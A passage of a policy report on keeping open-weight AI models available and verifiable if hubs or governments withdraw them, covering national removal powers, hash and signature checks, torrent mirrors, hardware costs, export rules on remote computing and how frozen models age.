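This offence poses little risk to ordinary users of open models. The risk is greater for anyone running a mirror that automatically copies every fine-tuned model on a hub, because some of those files may be illegal to possess in Britain and may not be identifiable by name. An archive in Britain therefore needs to screen the files it copies.

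Parliament could broaden the offence by replacing its test of purpose with a list of models or a level of capability, and British judges could not strike the statute down. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, they can only declare it incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, and Parliament then decides whether to change it. Such a law would be much harder to justify than the present offence, which covers tools with no ordinary lawful use.

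### China's rules on release and export

No Chinese statute gives developers a right to publish weights, and none generally forbids it. China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules exclude organisations that develop AI without offering it to the mainland public. A developer can therefore publish weights for users abroad without registering a chatbot, but a company that uses the same weights to offer a service to the mainland public must comply with the rules.

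The Chinese government's policy has been to encourage open releases, and drafts of a general AI law that Chinese academics wrote in 2024 proposed lighter duties for open-source developers. Neither the policy nor the drafts legally prevent officials from stopping a release. The Chinese constitution mentions freedom of speech and of scientific research, but Chinese courts do not strike down laws for violating it.

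Beijing could restrict exports of open models without passing a new law. It keeps a catalogue of technologies that need an export permit, and in 2020 it added entries covering recommendation algorithms, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok. It could add leading models in the same way. The Export Control Law of 2020 also lets the authorities impose temporary controls for up to two years. They can require a permit for an unlisted technology by notifying the exporter that the technology may endanger national security, much as the US Commerce Department does with an is-informed letter. Unlike US export rules, the law does not expressly exclude published technology, so Moonshot could not safely assume that posting its weights exempts them from export controls.

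The reported discussions in Beijing about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models had produced no public rule by early December. Such a rule would require a Chinese developer to withhold its next release and perhaps delete its Hugging Face page. But the Chinese authorities have no practical way to remove a file from an American server.

Chinese authorities have more power to restrict access within China. Since 2023, users in mainland China have needed special software to reach Hugging Face, so they rely on domestic hubs such as Alibaba's ModelScope. An order to those hubs to remove a model would stop most new downloads in China, but copies hosted elsewhere would stay online.

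### Shields and removal powers by jurisdiction

| Jurisdiction | Shield | Removal power | Reach over existing copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montana | Right to own and use computing resources, against state and local government only | A later state statute could override the shield | Depends on the later statute; federal bans apply regardless |
| United States, federal | No statute specifically for open models; general exemptions for published software and informational materials | Emergency powers and procurement orders; the Hawley and Lieu bills are not law | Emergency powers can extend to holding and use; Hawley's import ban would spare existing copies, and Lieu's bill would affect only large hosted services |
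| European Union | Exemption from some duties, which models with systemic risk lose | The Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall from providers; national authorities can act against AI systems | No direct reach over stored weights, but authorities can stop a product that uses them |
| United Kingdom | No statute specifically for open models | Proposed offence for models made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images | Includes possession, so holders would have to delete such files |
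| China | Policy support, but no enforceable right to release | Rules on public services, export permits and orders to domestic hubs | Strong over companies and hubs in China; almost none over copies abroad |

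## Keeping verified copies available when a host withdraws

A recall aimed at a developer or a hub does not affect most copies held by other people. Those copies are useful only if they are complete and their holders can show that they are genuine. Both are much easier to ensure while the model is lawful and its page is still online.

### How a hub delivers a model

In a model's repository on Hugging Face, "pointers" of a few lines of text each stand in for the largest files. The weights themselves sit in remote storage, as Hugging Face's *Xet* explains. To download a model, a program reads the pointers, looks up on a Hugging Face server which pieces make up each file, and fetches the pieces through a delivery network that keeps temporary copies near users. Hugging Face (2024) said in a blog post that all uploads went to one storage area that it rented from Amazon in Virginia (the us-east-1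 region). Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* now lets users pick a region for a new repository, so the storage may be less concentrated.

The hub is a single point of failure because one company runs the catalogue, the user accounts and the servers that record which pieces belong together, and it rents the storage from one supplier, Amazon. A decision by either company, or an order to either, can stop downloads worldwide. A fire or a broken disk would probably not destroy a model, because Amazon keeps the data in several buildings.

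A second copy of a model on the same hub should help if the first uploader deletes theirs, but not if the hub loses the data or has to withdraw the model. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, Hugging Face cuts files into small chunks, groups the chunks into 64 MB blocks and stores each block once, even if several repositories contain it. If a volunteer uploads Kimi K2 again under another account, both pages depend on the same blocks.

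### What Hugging Face can remove, and who will own it

Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) allow the company to remove content "at our sole discretion, if we have a concern about your Content". The company may also close an account without cause or end the whole service without notice. Someone who uses the site for free can generally recover no more than 50 dollars from the company. Hugging Face tries to delete a closed account's repositories within 90 days, but it does not delete copies that other users made.

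A host usually has milder options than withdrawing a model. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* lists possible responses to a model that users flag as high risk: showing it less prominently, asking the uploader to restrict access or make it private, and disabling access. In copyright disputes, the company's content policy gives the claimant 14 business days to sue after a counter-notice, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. The policy also lets the company moderate material outside its listed categories when new AI risks appear, and ConductAtlas notes that this clause sets no criteria or notice requirements.

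Enforcement has been uneven. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, Hugging Face took down several models that imitated the Chinese president singing but left up similar models of President Biden. Users can sometimes learn why a model was removed, because the company publishes some of the complaints it receives. The 2022 folder of Hugging Face's *takedown-notices* has entries for Stability AI and NovelAI, among others.

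Nvidia agreed on 3 September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about 12.9 billion dollars, Fortune's *It's official* (2026) reported. In its announcement, Nvidia said the hub hosts more than 3 million models and promised to keep it open to the entire AI ecosystem. It expects the purchase to close in the first half of 2027. Two people told Reuters that the Justice Department has been asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of one of the main channels through which people obtain AI models (*Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, carried by NDTV).

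Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep its promise of openness, since people who run open-weight models need chips. But it also needs the Commerce Department's permission to sell its best chips to some countries, so the government would have more leverage over the hub's owner than it has now. Nvidia warned in a securities filing that government restrictions could harm the Hugging Face platform, according to TechRadar's *'The planets aligned': Nvidia confirms $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*. The promise is also not part of any contract with users, and the hub can change its terms on ten days' notice.

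Hugging Face is far larger than any other hub. *Models Are Codes* (2024) counted 752,269 models there in July 2024 and only 1,720 on the ONNX Model Zoo, another of the fifteen most popular hubs. For Chinese models, the best second source is Alibaba's ModelScope, because a different company runs it in a different country. An American order to Hugging Face would not by itself remove a model from ModelScope. If the Chinese government restricted releases, though, ModelScope would probably be the first to delete the affected models. Nvidia's catalogue, NGC, is a separate source today but will share an owner with Hugging Face once the purchase closes.

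### How often models disappear

Nobody appears to have measured what share of open-weight models vanishes from hubs each year. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) reports the nearest figure. When its whole collection of repositories was rechecked, 95 of them, or 0.2 per cent, no longer opened. Some of these may only have been renamed, and the figure is not a yearly rate. It is also a poor guide to the models that matter most here, because most repositories on a hub are obscure and nobody has a reason to suppress them. WizardLM-2, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and VibeVoice were prominent models that their developers withdrew.

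Hosted models disappear much faster. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) audits a study that queried fifteen models through a hosted service between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, the service no longer offered ten of them. When a service drops an open model, anyone with a copy of the weights can still repeat the experiment. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) treats open-weight models as having no retirement date, which is reasonable only if the researcher kept the files rather than just citing a link.

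A company without its own copy of a model might plan to switch to another provider. *When the Model Retires* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that customers often cannot verify which model is answering them, so the company would have to trust the new provider's label.

Institutions also lose material they host. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026) identified 824 dead repositories of scholarly work in Europe. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had saved snapshots of 680 of them, but a snapshot of a web page rarely includes the large files the page links to.

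### Making a copy that others can verify

Suppose the example company wants to preserve the Chinese model in its product, and the law allows it to download and keep the files.

The company should first save the licence. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found no licence file in 93.4 per cent of the 6,664 models it checked. For many models, the only evidence of a licence is a label on the page, which the uploader can edit, as MiniMax did with M2. The company should therefore save a dated copy of the page along with any licence text. Hugging Face's terms are also worth saving. They require anyone who publishes a repository to grant other users an irrevocable licence, but only to use the content "through our Services and functionalities", so this licence probably does not cover a copy running elsewhere. If the model derives from an earlier one, the company needs the earlier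 licence too, but only 29.6 per cent of the 1.9 million models in the same audit had a base model listed.

The version matters as much as the licence, because the files in a repository can change. The name "main" always refers to the latest version, so two people who download "main" a month apart may get different weights. Each change to the repository also gets its own identifier, a 40-character string calculated from the repository's contents, including the pointers. Anyone who downloads by that identifier gets the same files each time.

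Next, the company has to download every file it needs, which may not be every file on the page. Hugging Face's guide to its command-line tool shows that a full download of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, would include 26 files. Eleven of them hold weights and total 5.6 GB, but they are mostly the same model in formats for different software. The safetensors version takes 548 MB, so a user who wants only that one can save about 90% of the space.

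Saving space this way can leave out files the model needs. An example command in the same guide downloads only files whose names end in ".safetensors". For a language model, that would omit the tokenizer and the configuration file, which together take up a few megabytes. It is safer to exclude the duplicate weights by name and download everything else.

The company then checks that the files arrived intact. Hugging Face's pointers record the size and SHA-256 hash of each large file, according to its *Xet History & Overview*. SHA-256 is a standard way of calculating a hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same result. The company calculates the hash of each file in its own copy and compares it with the recorded one. Hugging Face's "hf cache verify" command does this, but it relies on the hub's list of hashes, so it is of little use once the page has gone. The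 company should save the list and give a copy to someone else.

A matching hash proves only that two files are the same. If an intruder took over the developer's account and replaced both the weights and the pointer, the hashes would still match.

Digital signatures deal with part of this problem. The developer lists the hashes of all the files and signs the list with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature without the key. The software package *model-signing 1.1.1* checks the signature, then recalculates the hashes and compares them with the signed list. It can use Sigstore, a free signing service that ties a signature to an identity and records it in a public log that only accepts additions. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, presented a common format for model signatures in June 2025 (OpenSSF (2025)). Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports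 that Nvidia has signed all its own models in NGC since March 2025.

An archive cannot add a developer's signature to a model that was released without one. It can sign its own list of hashes, which shows what files it held but not where they came from. The next best evidence of an unsigned model's origin is matching hashes from two sources that obtained the files separately, such as the developer's pages on Hugging Face and ModelScope.

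Older weight files often use pickle, a Python format that contains instructions for rebuilding data. A malicious pickle file can run any program its creator chooses while the model loads. A safetensors file holds a header with the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. The security blog Hive Security points out that, by design, it cannot run code. The rest of the download may still be unsafe, because a model that comes with its own inference code has to run that code.

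If a developer published only a pickle file, an archive should keep that file because its hash is the one other people can check. The archive should also make a safetensors version on an isolated machine. Quantisation permanently discards detail, so the archive should keep the original weights, from which anyone can make quantised copies later.

### BitTorrent and IPFS

The address of a copy on a second website also stops working when that site's operator withdraws. BitTorrent and IPFS identify files by their hashes, so a user can download them from anyone sharing them.

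BitTorrent splits a set of files into pieces, about 30,000 of them for a 500 GB model with 16 MB pieces. The publisher makes a small torrent file that lists the hash of every piece, and a hash of that list identifies the whole torrent. A "magnet link" is a web link that contains the hash that identifies the torrent. A user's program looks for other computers that have the torrent, downloads different pieces from several of them and checks each piece against its hash. If a piece doesn't match, the program discards it and tries another computer. Users who share a complete copy are called seeders.

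Someone who starts from the right hash gets the right files, even from strangers. However, the hash doesn't guarantee that anyone is seeding them. If the last seeder switches off, the link still identifies the model, but nobody can download it. If the remaining users are all missing the same piece, none of them can finish the download.

The InterPlanetary File System (IPFS) works in a similar way but addresses individual blocks of data. A program splits a file into blocks, hashes them and links the hashes in a tree. The hash at the top becomes the file's content identifier, or CID, and anyone with the CID can look up which computers on the network hold the blocks. A computer that has fetched blocks may delete them when it clears out old data, unless its owner "pins" the file. Companies offer pinning for a fee, and the protection ends when the customer stops paying. The CID depends on how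 the program split the file, so the same file can have several CIDs. An archive should therefore also publish the SHA-256 hash of the whole file.

Neither system makes anyone keep a copy or changes the law for those who do. BitTorrent programs normally upload pieces to others while they download, so a user who means only to download a model also distributes it and has to meet any licence conditions on distribution.

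The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA weights shows the difference between an exact copy and a lawful one. In February, Meta announced its first LLaMA models and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them, under a licence that excluded commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a torrent of the weights on the message board 4chan. The files spread widely, and Meta sent takedown notices but could not recall them. Downloaders could check each piece against the torrent's hashes, but they had no licence from Meta. In June, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, questioning how the company had released the model.

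Mistral also used BitTorrent, but for authorised releases. In September 2023 it posted a magnet link for its first model, Mistral 7B, which it released under Apache 2.0. In December it posted a link to a larger model, Mixtral 8x7B, without explanation, and announced it three days later. Until then, people who had the weights had to adapt existing code to run them. Mistral also put its models on Hugging Face, so the torrents served more to launch the models than to preserve them.

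### How many mirrors, and where

Size is less of an obstacle than it sounds. A model with one trillion parameters at 4 bits each takes up

10^12 × 4 bits ÷ 8 = 5 × 10^11 bytes, or 500 GB.

A 500 GB model takes about 67 minutes to transfer at 1 Gbit/s and about 11 hours at 100 Mbit/s, and a 20 TB hard drive holds forty models of that size. Copying an entire hub is much harder, so an archive has to choose what to keep. Users uploaded 130.8 TB to Hugging Face on 11 October 2024 alone, which a mirror with a 1 Gbit/s connection would need about twelve days to download.

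Suppose five people each run a mirror of the model, and each mirror has a 20 per cent chance of disappearing within a year because its owner loses interest, runs out of money or has a disk failure. (The number is invented, since nobody has measured the real one.) If these losses are independent, the chance of losing all five is

0.2^5 = 0.00032, or about 0.03 per cent.

Now add a 10 per cent chance of one legal order that removes all five. The result is

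0.1 + 0.9 × 0.00032 ≈ 0.1003, or about 10 per cent.

Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the order, and adding mirrors subject to the same order does not reduce that risk. The table compares other arrangements, on the assumption that each country independently has a 10 per cent chance of issuing an order.

| Mirrors | Chance that none is left after a year |
|---|---|
| Five in one country | 10.03% |
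| Ten in one country | 10.00% |
| One in each of two countries | 7.8% |
| Three in one country, two in another | 1.5% |

Two mirrors in separate countries protect access better than ten in a single country. The advantage shrinks if the two governments tend to act together, as close allies may. The mirrors also need separate owners, because a court can order a company to delete files on its servers abroad.

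A host must obey any order that binds it, even if other hosts have copies. If the United States banned hosting a model, an American mirror would have to stop serving it, but a library in a country with no such ban could lawfully keep the model available.

If nobody replaces lost mirrors, each of the five has an 11 per cent chance of lasting ten years (0.8^10), and there is a 57 per cent chance that none will be left by then, even without a legal order. If the owners check once a year and replace any lost mirrors, that second figure falls to about 0.3 per cent.

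### Who should hold the copies

National and university libraries tend to outlast companies, and they have some protection under copyright law. In the United States, section 108 of the Copyright Act lets a library make up to three copies of a published work to replace one that is lost, damaged or in an obsolete format, if it cannot buy a new one at a fair price. This is little help with a model, because the hub's page may be gone by the time the library needs a replacement. Section 108 also does not override a contract the library accepted when it got the file. To copy a model in advance, a library needs a licence that allows it, as MIT and Apache 2.0 do.

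EU law suits this purpose better than American law. Article 6 of the 2019 copyright directive lets libraries, archives and museums copy works in their permanent collections to preserve them, and a contract cannot take this right away. Neither the American nor the European rule allows a library to offer the copies to the public for download, but a library can keep a "dark" copy, which it stores and checks without giving the public access. If a later law banned only hosting, the library could still keep that copy.

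Independent archives are often quicker to collect material and more willing to offer it to the public, which exposes them to more legal claims. The Internet Archive lost a copyright case in 2024 over lending scans of printed books, although it is a non-profit and lent each scan to a limited number of readers. An archive that chooses which models to store also cannot rely on the safe harbour for hosts described earlier, because it covers only material stored at users' direction.

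Companies that use a model have the money to keep it and good reason to test it, but they have no duty to anyone else and will probably delete the files when they change products. A company that keeps its copy private avoids most of the legal risk a host faces. It can still be ordered to destroy the copy because of the training data, and government contract rules may stop it from using the model. One option is to pay a software escrow firm, which holds copies of software for clients, to keep a second set of the files.

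Volunteers are the fastest to copy models that a host withdraws. After the model-sharing site Civitai announced in May 2025 that it would ban models that imitate real people, its users organised on Discord and moved many of these models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. People had used such models to make sexual images without the subjects' consent, so the effort preserved models that arguably should have disappeared. Volunteers who copy everything take on the legal risk of every model, usually without a lawyer or company to protect them from a claim. They can also lose interest. Leu-AI Archive, a project to copy Hugging Face models to other storage providers, had one member and one public list of links in early 2025.

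A sensible mix of hosts for an important model would be a library that keeps a copy closed to the public, an archive abroad that offers downloads, and a company that runs the model every day.

### Testing a copy and recognising failure

A file can have the right hash and still be useless if something it needs is missing. The holder should therefore load the model on a machine with no internet connection, because many programs download missing files from the hub without notifying the user. The holder should then run a few fixed prompts, with the program set to choose the most probable token each time, and save the answers with the files so that later holders can repeat the prompts and compare. Small differences are normal on other hardware, but gibberish suggests a fault.

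A trillion-parameter model needs a very large server for this, which a library may have to rent for an afternoon. A library that cannot rent one can at least check that the weight files' headers match the configuration file.

| Failure | Sign | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Altered or damaged file | The hash differs from the saved list | Replace it from another custodian |
| Missing or wrong tokenizer | An error on loading, or gibberish in the answers | Get the tokenizer from the same version of the model |
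| Dead torrent | No seeders, or a download that stops short of 100 per cent | Ask other custodians for the missing pieces and check them against the torrent's hashes |
| Reused name | The page returns with a new history and different hashes | Ignore the name and use the saved version identifier |
| Lost provenance | The model runs, but nobody can tie it to a developer, version or licence | Compare its hashes with other archives' lists |

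After a user deletes a Hugging Face account, someone else can register the same name and upload a different model at the old address. *Model Namespace Reuse*, by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that an attacker can use this to run malicious code on the systems of companies that fetch models by name alone.

Lost provenance is the hardest failure to repair. Renaming a file does not change its hash, but quantising it or converting it to another format does, so the new file no longer matches any list of known hashes. Its holder cannot show which licence applies to it. A federal contractor would have the further problem of being unable to rule out that the file contains DeepSeek's weights.

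## Keeping a model usable: hardware, software and newer releases

A library can test its copy of a large model on a server rented for an afternoon. The example company serves customers at all hours, so it needs machines it can count on, software that still supports the model and, after a year or two, a newer model.

### Memory and speed

Large models run on accelerators, chips that do the arithmetic of a neural network far faster than an ordinary processor. Most are graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia. An accelerator is fast only when the data it needs is in its own memory, so a model has to fit into the combined memory of the accelerators running it. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has 80 GB of memory.

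At 4 bits per weight, a model with one trillion parameters takes up 500 GB. Holding it requires at least seven H100s, which have 560 GB of memory in total and leave little room for anything else. A standard server has eight, with 640 GB. That leaves 140 GB of working memory, which the model needs to store intermediate results for every token of every conversation in progress.

Real files are often larger than this because developers keep some parts of a model at higher precision. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, a one-trillion-parameter model from November 2025, takes about 594 GB, although most of its weights are stored at 4 bits. That leaves 46 GB free on eight H100s. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need 1.4 TB at 4 bits.

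Kimi K2 uses only 32 billion of its weights for each token, so at 4 bits per weight the machine has to read about 16 GB per token. A server with ordinary memory that delivers 400 GB a second could therefore generate at most 25 tokens a second for one user. Reading the weights from a fast solid-state drive, at 7 GB a second, would take more than two seconds per token. A researcher who can tolerate these speeds could run the model without accelerators, but a business with hundreds of simultaneous users could not.

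### What the hardware costs

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives hourly rents for four Nvidia chips on 28 November. Multiplied by eight, they come to:

| Eight accelerators | Combined memory | Rent per hour | Rent per year, running constantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 640 GB | 23.60 dollars | 207,000 dollars |
| H200 | 1,128 GB | 55.04 dollars | 482,000 dollars |
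| B200 | about 1,440 GB | 76.16 dollars | 667,000 dollars |
| B300 | about 2,300 GB | 86.80 dollars | 760,000 dollars |

A library that needs eight H100s for four hours would pay less than 100 dollars at these rates, though it may be quoted more. In mid-October, completed H100 rentals averaged 2.74 dollars an hour on one index, while the median advertised price was 3.53 dollars, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The largest cloud companies charge even more. In September, IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, found on-demand prices of roughly 6.88 to 14.24 dollars per GPU-hour at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

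Rental prices have also been rising. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reported that H200s cost 160 per cent more to rent than in January and H100s 35 per cent more. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found on-demand capacity sold out for every type of GPU early in 2026. If a provider cancels a company's contract in such a market, the company could have a legal right to use its model and an intact copy of it but nowhere to run it. Prices have risen much faster for the newest chips than for older ones. In *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, Sarı (2026) reports that the median posted price for chips released since 2024 rose from 2.12 to 5.45 dollars in two years, while the median for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose only from 1.35 to 1.60. The slower rise helps anyone preserving an older model that runs on older chips.

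Buying chips gives more security than renting them. IntuitionLabs cites estimates of 3 to 5 million dollars for a rack of 72 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, so eight chips would account for roughly 330,000 to 560,000 dollars. At the B300 rents above, a buyer who kept the chips busy would recover that in five to nine months, not counting electricity, space and staff.

For many companies, paying a host per token is cheaper than either. Uren notes that the House report found American models up to 30 times dearer per token than Chinese ones through hosted services but did not cost self-hosting. A rough calculation is possible. When Moonshot launched Kimi K2 it charged 0.60 dollars per million tokens the model read and 2.50 dollars per million it wrote. Suppose a support assistant as busy as Airbnb's handles 80,000 exchanges a day, and reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500 in each. (These two numbers are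 invented.) The daily bill would be

80,000 × (2,000 × 0.60 + 500 × 2.50) ÷ 1,000,000 = 196 dollars.

Eight rented H100s cost 566 dollars a day, 370 dollars more than paying a provider to serve the model. The company would no longer depend on that provider, but it would still depend on the owner of the machines.

### What smaller and more compressed models give up

A company that can't afford eight accelerators can quantise the model further. At 2 bits per weight, a trillion parameters take up 250 GB, which fits on four H100s. On 3 December, *Cloud GPU Rental*, a price tracker, listed eight RTX 4090 graphics cards with 384 GB of memory in total for 3.74 dollars an hour. An ordinary RTX 4090 has 24 GB, so these were presumably modified. The eight cards would hold the 2-bit version for about a sixth of the price of eight H100s.

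At 2 bits, each weight can take only four values, apart from a scaling factor shared with neighbouring weights, so rounding errors are much larger than at 4 bits, which allows sixteen values. A model may still write fluently but make more mistakes in code or long calculations, so a holder should test it on the intended task before relying on it.

A smaller model is the other option. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released under Apache 2.0 in August 2025, runs on a single 80 GB accelerator. It reasons well for its size but can store fewer facts than a larger model. In OpenAI's test of questions about public figures, it gave false answers 49 per cent of the time, against 36 per cent for the company's closed o4-mini. This weakness would affect a company less if the model could look up facts in a database.

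### Own machines, commercial hosts and volunteers

| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Its own machines | A court, agency or legislature with power over the company | Challenge the order; nobody else has to cooperate |
| A commercial host | The same bodies, and also the host or anyone who can give the host orders | Take the same weights to another host |
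| Volunteers' machines | The same bodies, as far as the company's own use goes; volunteers, by leaving | Wait for others to join, or run the missing part itself |

The example company rents its servers, which puts it between the first two rows. It decides which model runs, but the provider can end the contract.

Sharing a model among volunteers began with Petals, a system that Alexander Borzunov and colleagues introduced in 2022. Each volunteer's machine stores a few of the model's layers. A machine with the first layers runs them, and the results go on to the next machine. The data passes through all the layers again for each token. If a volunteer disconnects, the program looks for another with the same layers.

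Petals reached up to 6 tokens a second with Llama 2 70B, and up to 4 with the larger Falcon 180B. The example model would be harder to run this way, because its weights alone would fill 21 home graphics cards with 24 GB each. If passing results from one machine to the next took 50 milliseconds, the network would add about a second to every token, and a 400-token answer would take about seven minutes.

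More recent systems mostly link machines in one place. *prima.cpp*, from 2025, ran a 70-billion-parameter model across a handful of ordinary home devices at about 1.5 tokens a second. In December 2025 the hardware reviewer Jeff Geerling used software called exo to run Kimi K2 Thinking at nearly 30 tokens a second on four Apple desktop computers connected by cable. That speed is comfortable for one person. The computers cost about $40,000, which is a relatively cheap way to own the hardware, but the user still has to own it.

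Volunteer networks are a poor option for a business. Volunteers might reconstruct a user's text from the intermediate results they receive, and a malicious one could return false results, so a company could not send its customers' messages through such a network. Volunteers also store and serve part of the weights, so a ban on hosting might apply to each of them. The network could be useful to an individual who wants occasional access to a banned model, if enough people abroad kept it running.

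### A ban aimed at companies

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI in business at the Wharton School, is among those who argue that a government could end most use of open models without recalling any files, by barring companies from using or hosting models it had not approved. Downloads would continue on torrents and foreign websites, but most people use AI through an employer or a commercial product, and those employers and products would switch to approved models.

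The example company would almost certainly obey. Its directors would not risk prosecution to save money on tokens, and its cloud provider would refuse to serve the model. Insurance policies generally exclude deliberate lawbreaking, and since January 2026 American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability cover altogether. Corporate customers often make suppliers promise that a product complies with the law, and continuing to run the model secretly would break those promises. If the company had a federal contract, it might also have to report the model, as contractors already do with DeepSeek's products.

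Officials don't need to inspect disks for any of this, because insurers, customers and auditors do much of the enforcement. As noted earlier, Anysphere was considering a switch even without such a law.

Huawei's history suggests that the change could be slow. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, a congressional committee warned about the company's network equipment in 2012, but small, mostly rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley that companies will "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money up front. However, the carriers were ignoring a warning, and companies may respond differently to a prohibition with penalties.

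A company can also break the rule without knowing it. If a supplier built its product on a renamed Chinese model, the buyer may unknowingly give an auditor a wrong answer. The committees' proposed inventory of AI components would reduce this problem, but it would also make a ban easier to enforce.

Mollick's argument therefore seems right about lawful business use in the country that imposes the ban. It does not apply to companies in other countries, whose engineers would keep maintaining the software and hosting copies, or to criminals, who are not audited. A ban intended to prevent misuse would thus stop the users who pose the least risk.

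Whether such a ban cuts off access also depends on who may apply for approval. If only the developer can apply, a Chinese laboratory with no American business may not bother, and its models will stay unapproved. Legislators could avoid this by letting users, hosts and archives submit models too.

### The remote-computing rule

The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule controls chips in overseas data centres but does not restrict running open-weight models as such. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting round existing chip restrictions through data centres in third countries.

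The new section 744.24 of the export regulations requires a licence for sending advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the sender knows that the centre provides, or will provide, certain companies with computing power totalling more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The bureau calculates this measure from a chip's operations per second and the number of bits in each operation. According to the National Law Review (2026), the companies are those headquartered in Macau or a group of countries that includes China, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there.

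An H100 scores about 15,800. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s or H200s. The eight H100s that can run the example model amount to about 1 per cent of that threshold.

Whether section 744.24 applies does not depend on the model's origin. A host in Frankfurt can serve Kimi K2 to German customers without triggering the rule, but may trigger it by renting a thousand H100s to a Chinese company that runs Llama. The rule does not cover the example company's servers in the United States at any size.

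The rule binds data-centre operators as well as exporters. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that it covers operators that had no part in importing the chips, and makes no exception for American companies' data centres abroad. If an operator starts providing restricted access with chips it already has, the bureau treats the change as a new transfer that needs permission. An exception for systems that recommend products or content does not cover those that generate new content, so a chatbot would not qualify.

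Another part of the rule could affect people who only want to run an open model. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer wants them for, unless the recipient is American-owned and the supplier files monthly reports. A supplier may need a licence to sell H200s even to a Brazilian university with no Chinese customers. EconoTimes reported in late November that Nvidia had asked manufacturing partners to hold server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries.

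The bureau may lack the power to impose all of these restrictions, because it used to treat remote access as outside export control. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill on remote access that Congress has not passed. A court could therefore reject the restrictions on operators and leave the older controls on shipping chips in place.

The rule could also add to the delays in Chinese releases described earlier. Moonshot prefers to rent computing power overseas, and a person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that Kimi K4 could be delayed until about mid-2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. One source in the same story said that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for the earlier delay to Zhipu's GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion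 parameters. Meanwhile, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and which the company claims matches models three or four times its size. If that is true, shortages could push developers towards models that are easier for others to run.

Future chips may have built-in controls. The Chip Security Act, a 2025 bill, would require exported chips to verify their location, and researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless an authority renews a digital permit. The permit system is still only a proposal, but it would let an outside authority disable a company's private servers.

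### How a frozen model ages

A preserved model's weights do not decay, but the model becomes outdated as the world changes. Its training data contains nothing about later events, so a coding assistant from 2025 may recommend a software library that has since been found insecure. The model's owner can supply current documents with each question, which helps with facts more than with skills.

Software support can lapse within a few years. Version 5 of Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many people use to load models, dropped support for weights in the older TensorFlow format. In 2025, version 13 of CUDA, the software layer between programs and Nvidia's chips, ended support for several generations of GPU, including the V100, released in 2017. A holder can save a model with all the software it needs, but may then need old hardware to run it.

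Saved software also keeps its flaws. In April 2025 the maintainers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, fixed an error with the maximum severity score of 10 that let attackers run their own code on servers with one particular configuration. An archive that froze its software a month earlier would still have the error, so it should keep the model off the public internet or have someone adapt the model's code to newer versions of the software.

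Developers also have little reason to fix flaws in the weights of older models. If researchers discover a phrase that makes Kimi K2 ignore its instructions after its developer has moved on to K4, the example company can fine-tune its own copy or filter the model's inputs and outputs, at its own expense.

### The gap between open and closed models

A frozen model also falls behind its competitors. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. This is roughly a comparison of open and closed models, because nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight and the leading American ones were closed. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated that open models from any country lagged by about three months on average.

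The House chairmen wrote that the assumption of a safe six-month lag "no longer holds in critical areas", particularly cybersecurity. They cite a September report by an unnamed American developer that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer competes with Zhipu, and five months is close to six. The example therefore better supports a lag of about half a year than the claim that the gap has closed.

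If new open releases stopped and closed models kept improving at the same rate, a seven-month gap between open and closed models would grow to nineteen months within a year. A slowdown in releases would widen the gap less. If Moonshot released a model every twelve months instead of every six, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three.

### Who could supply the next models

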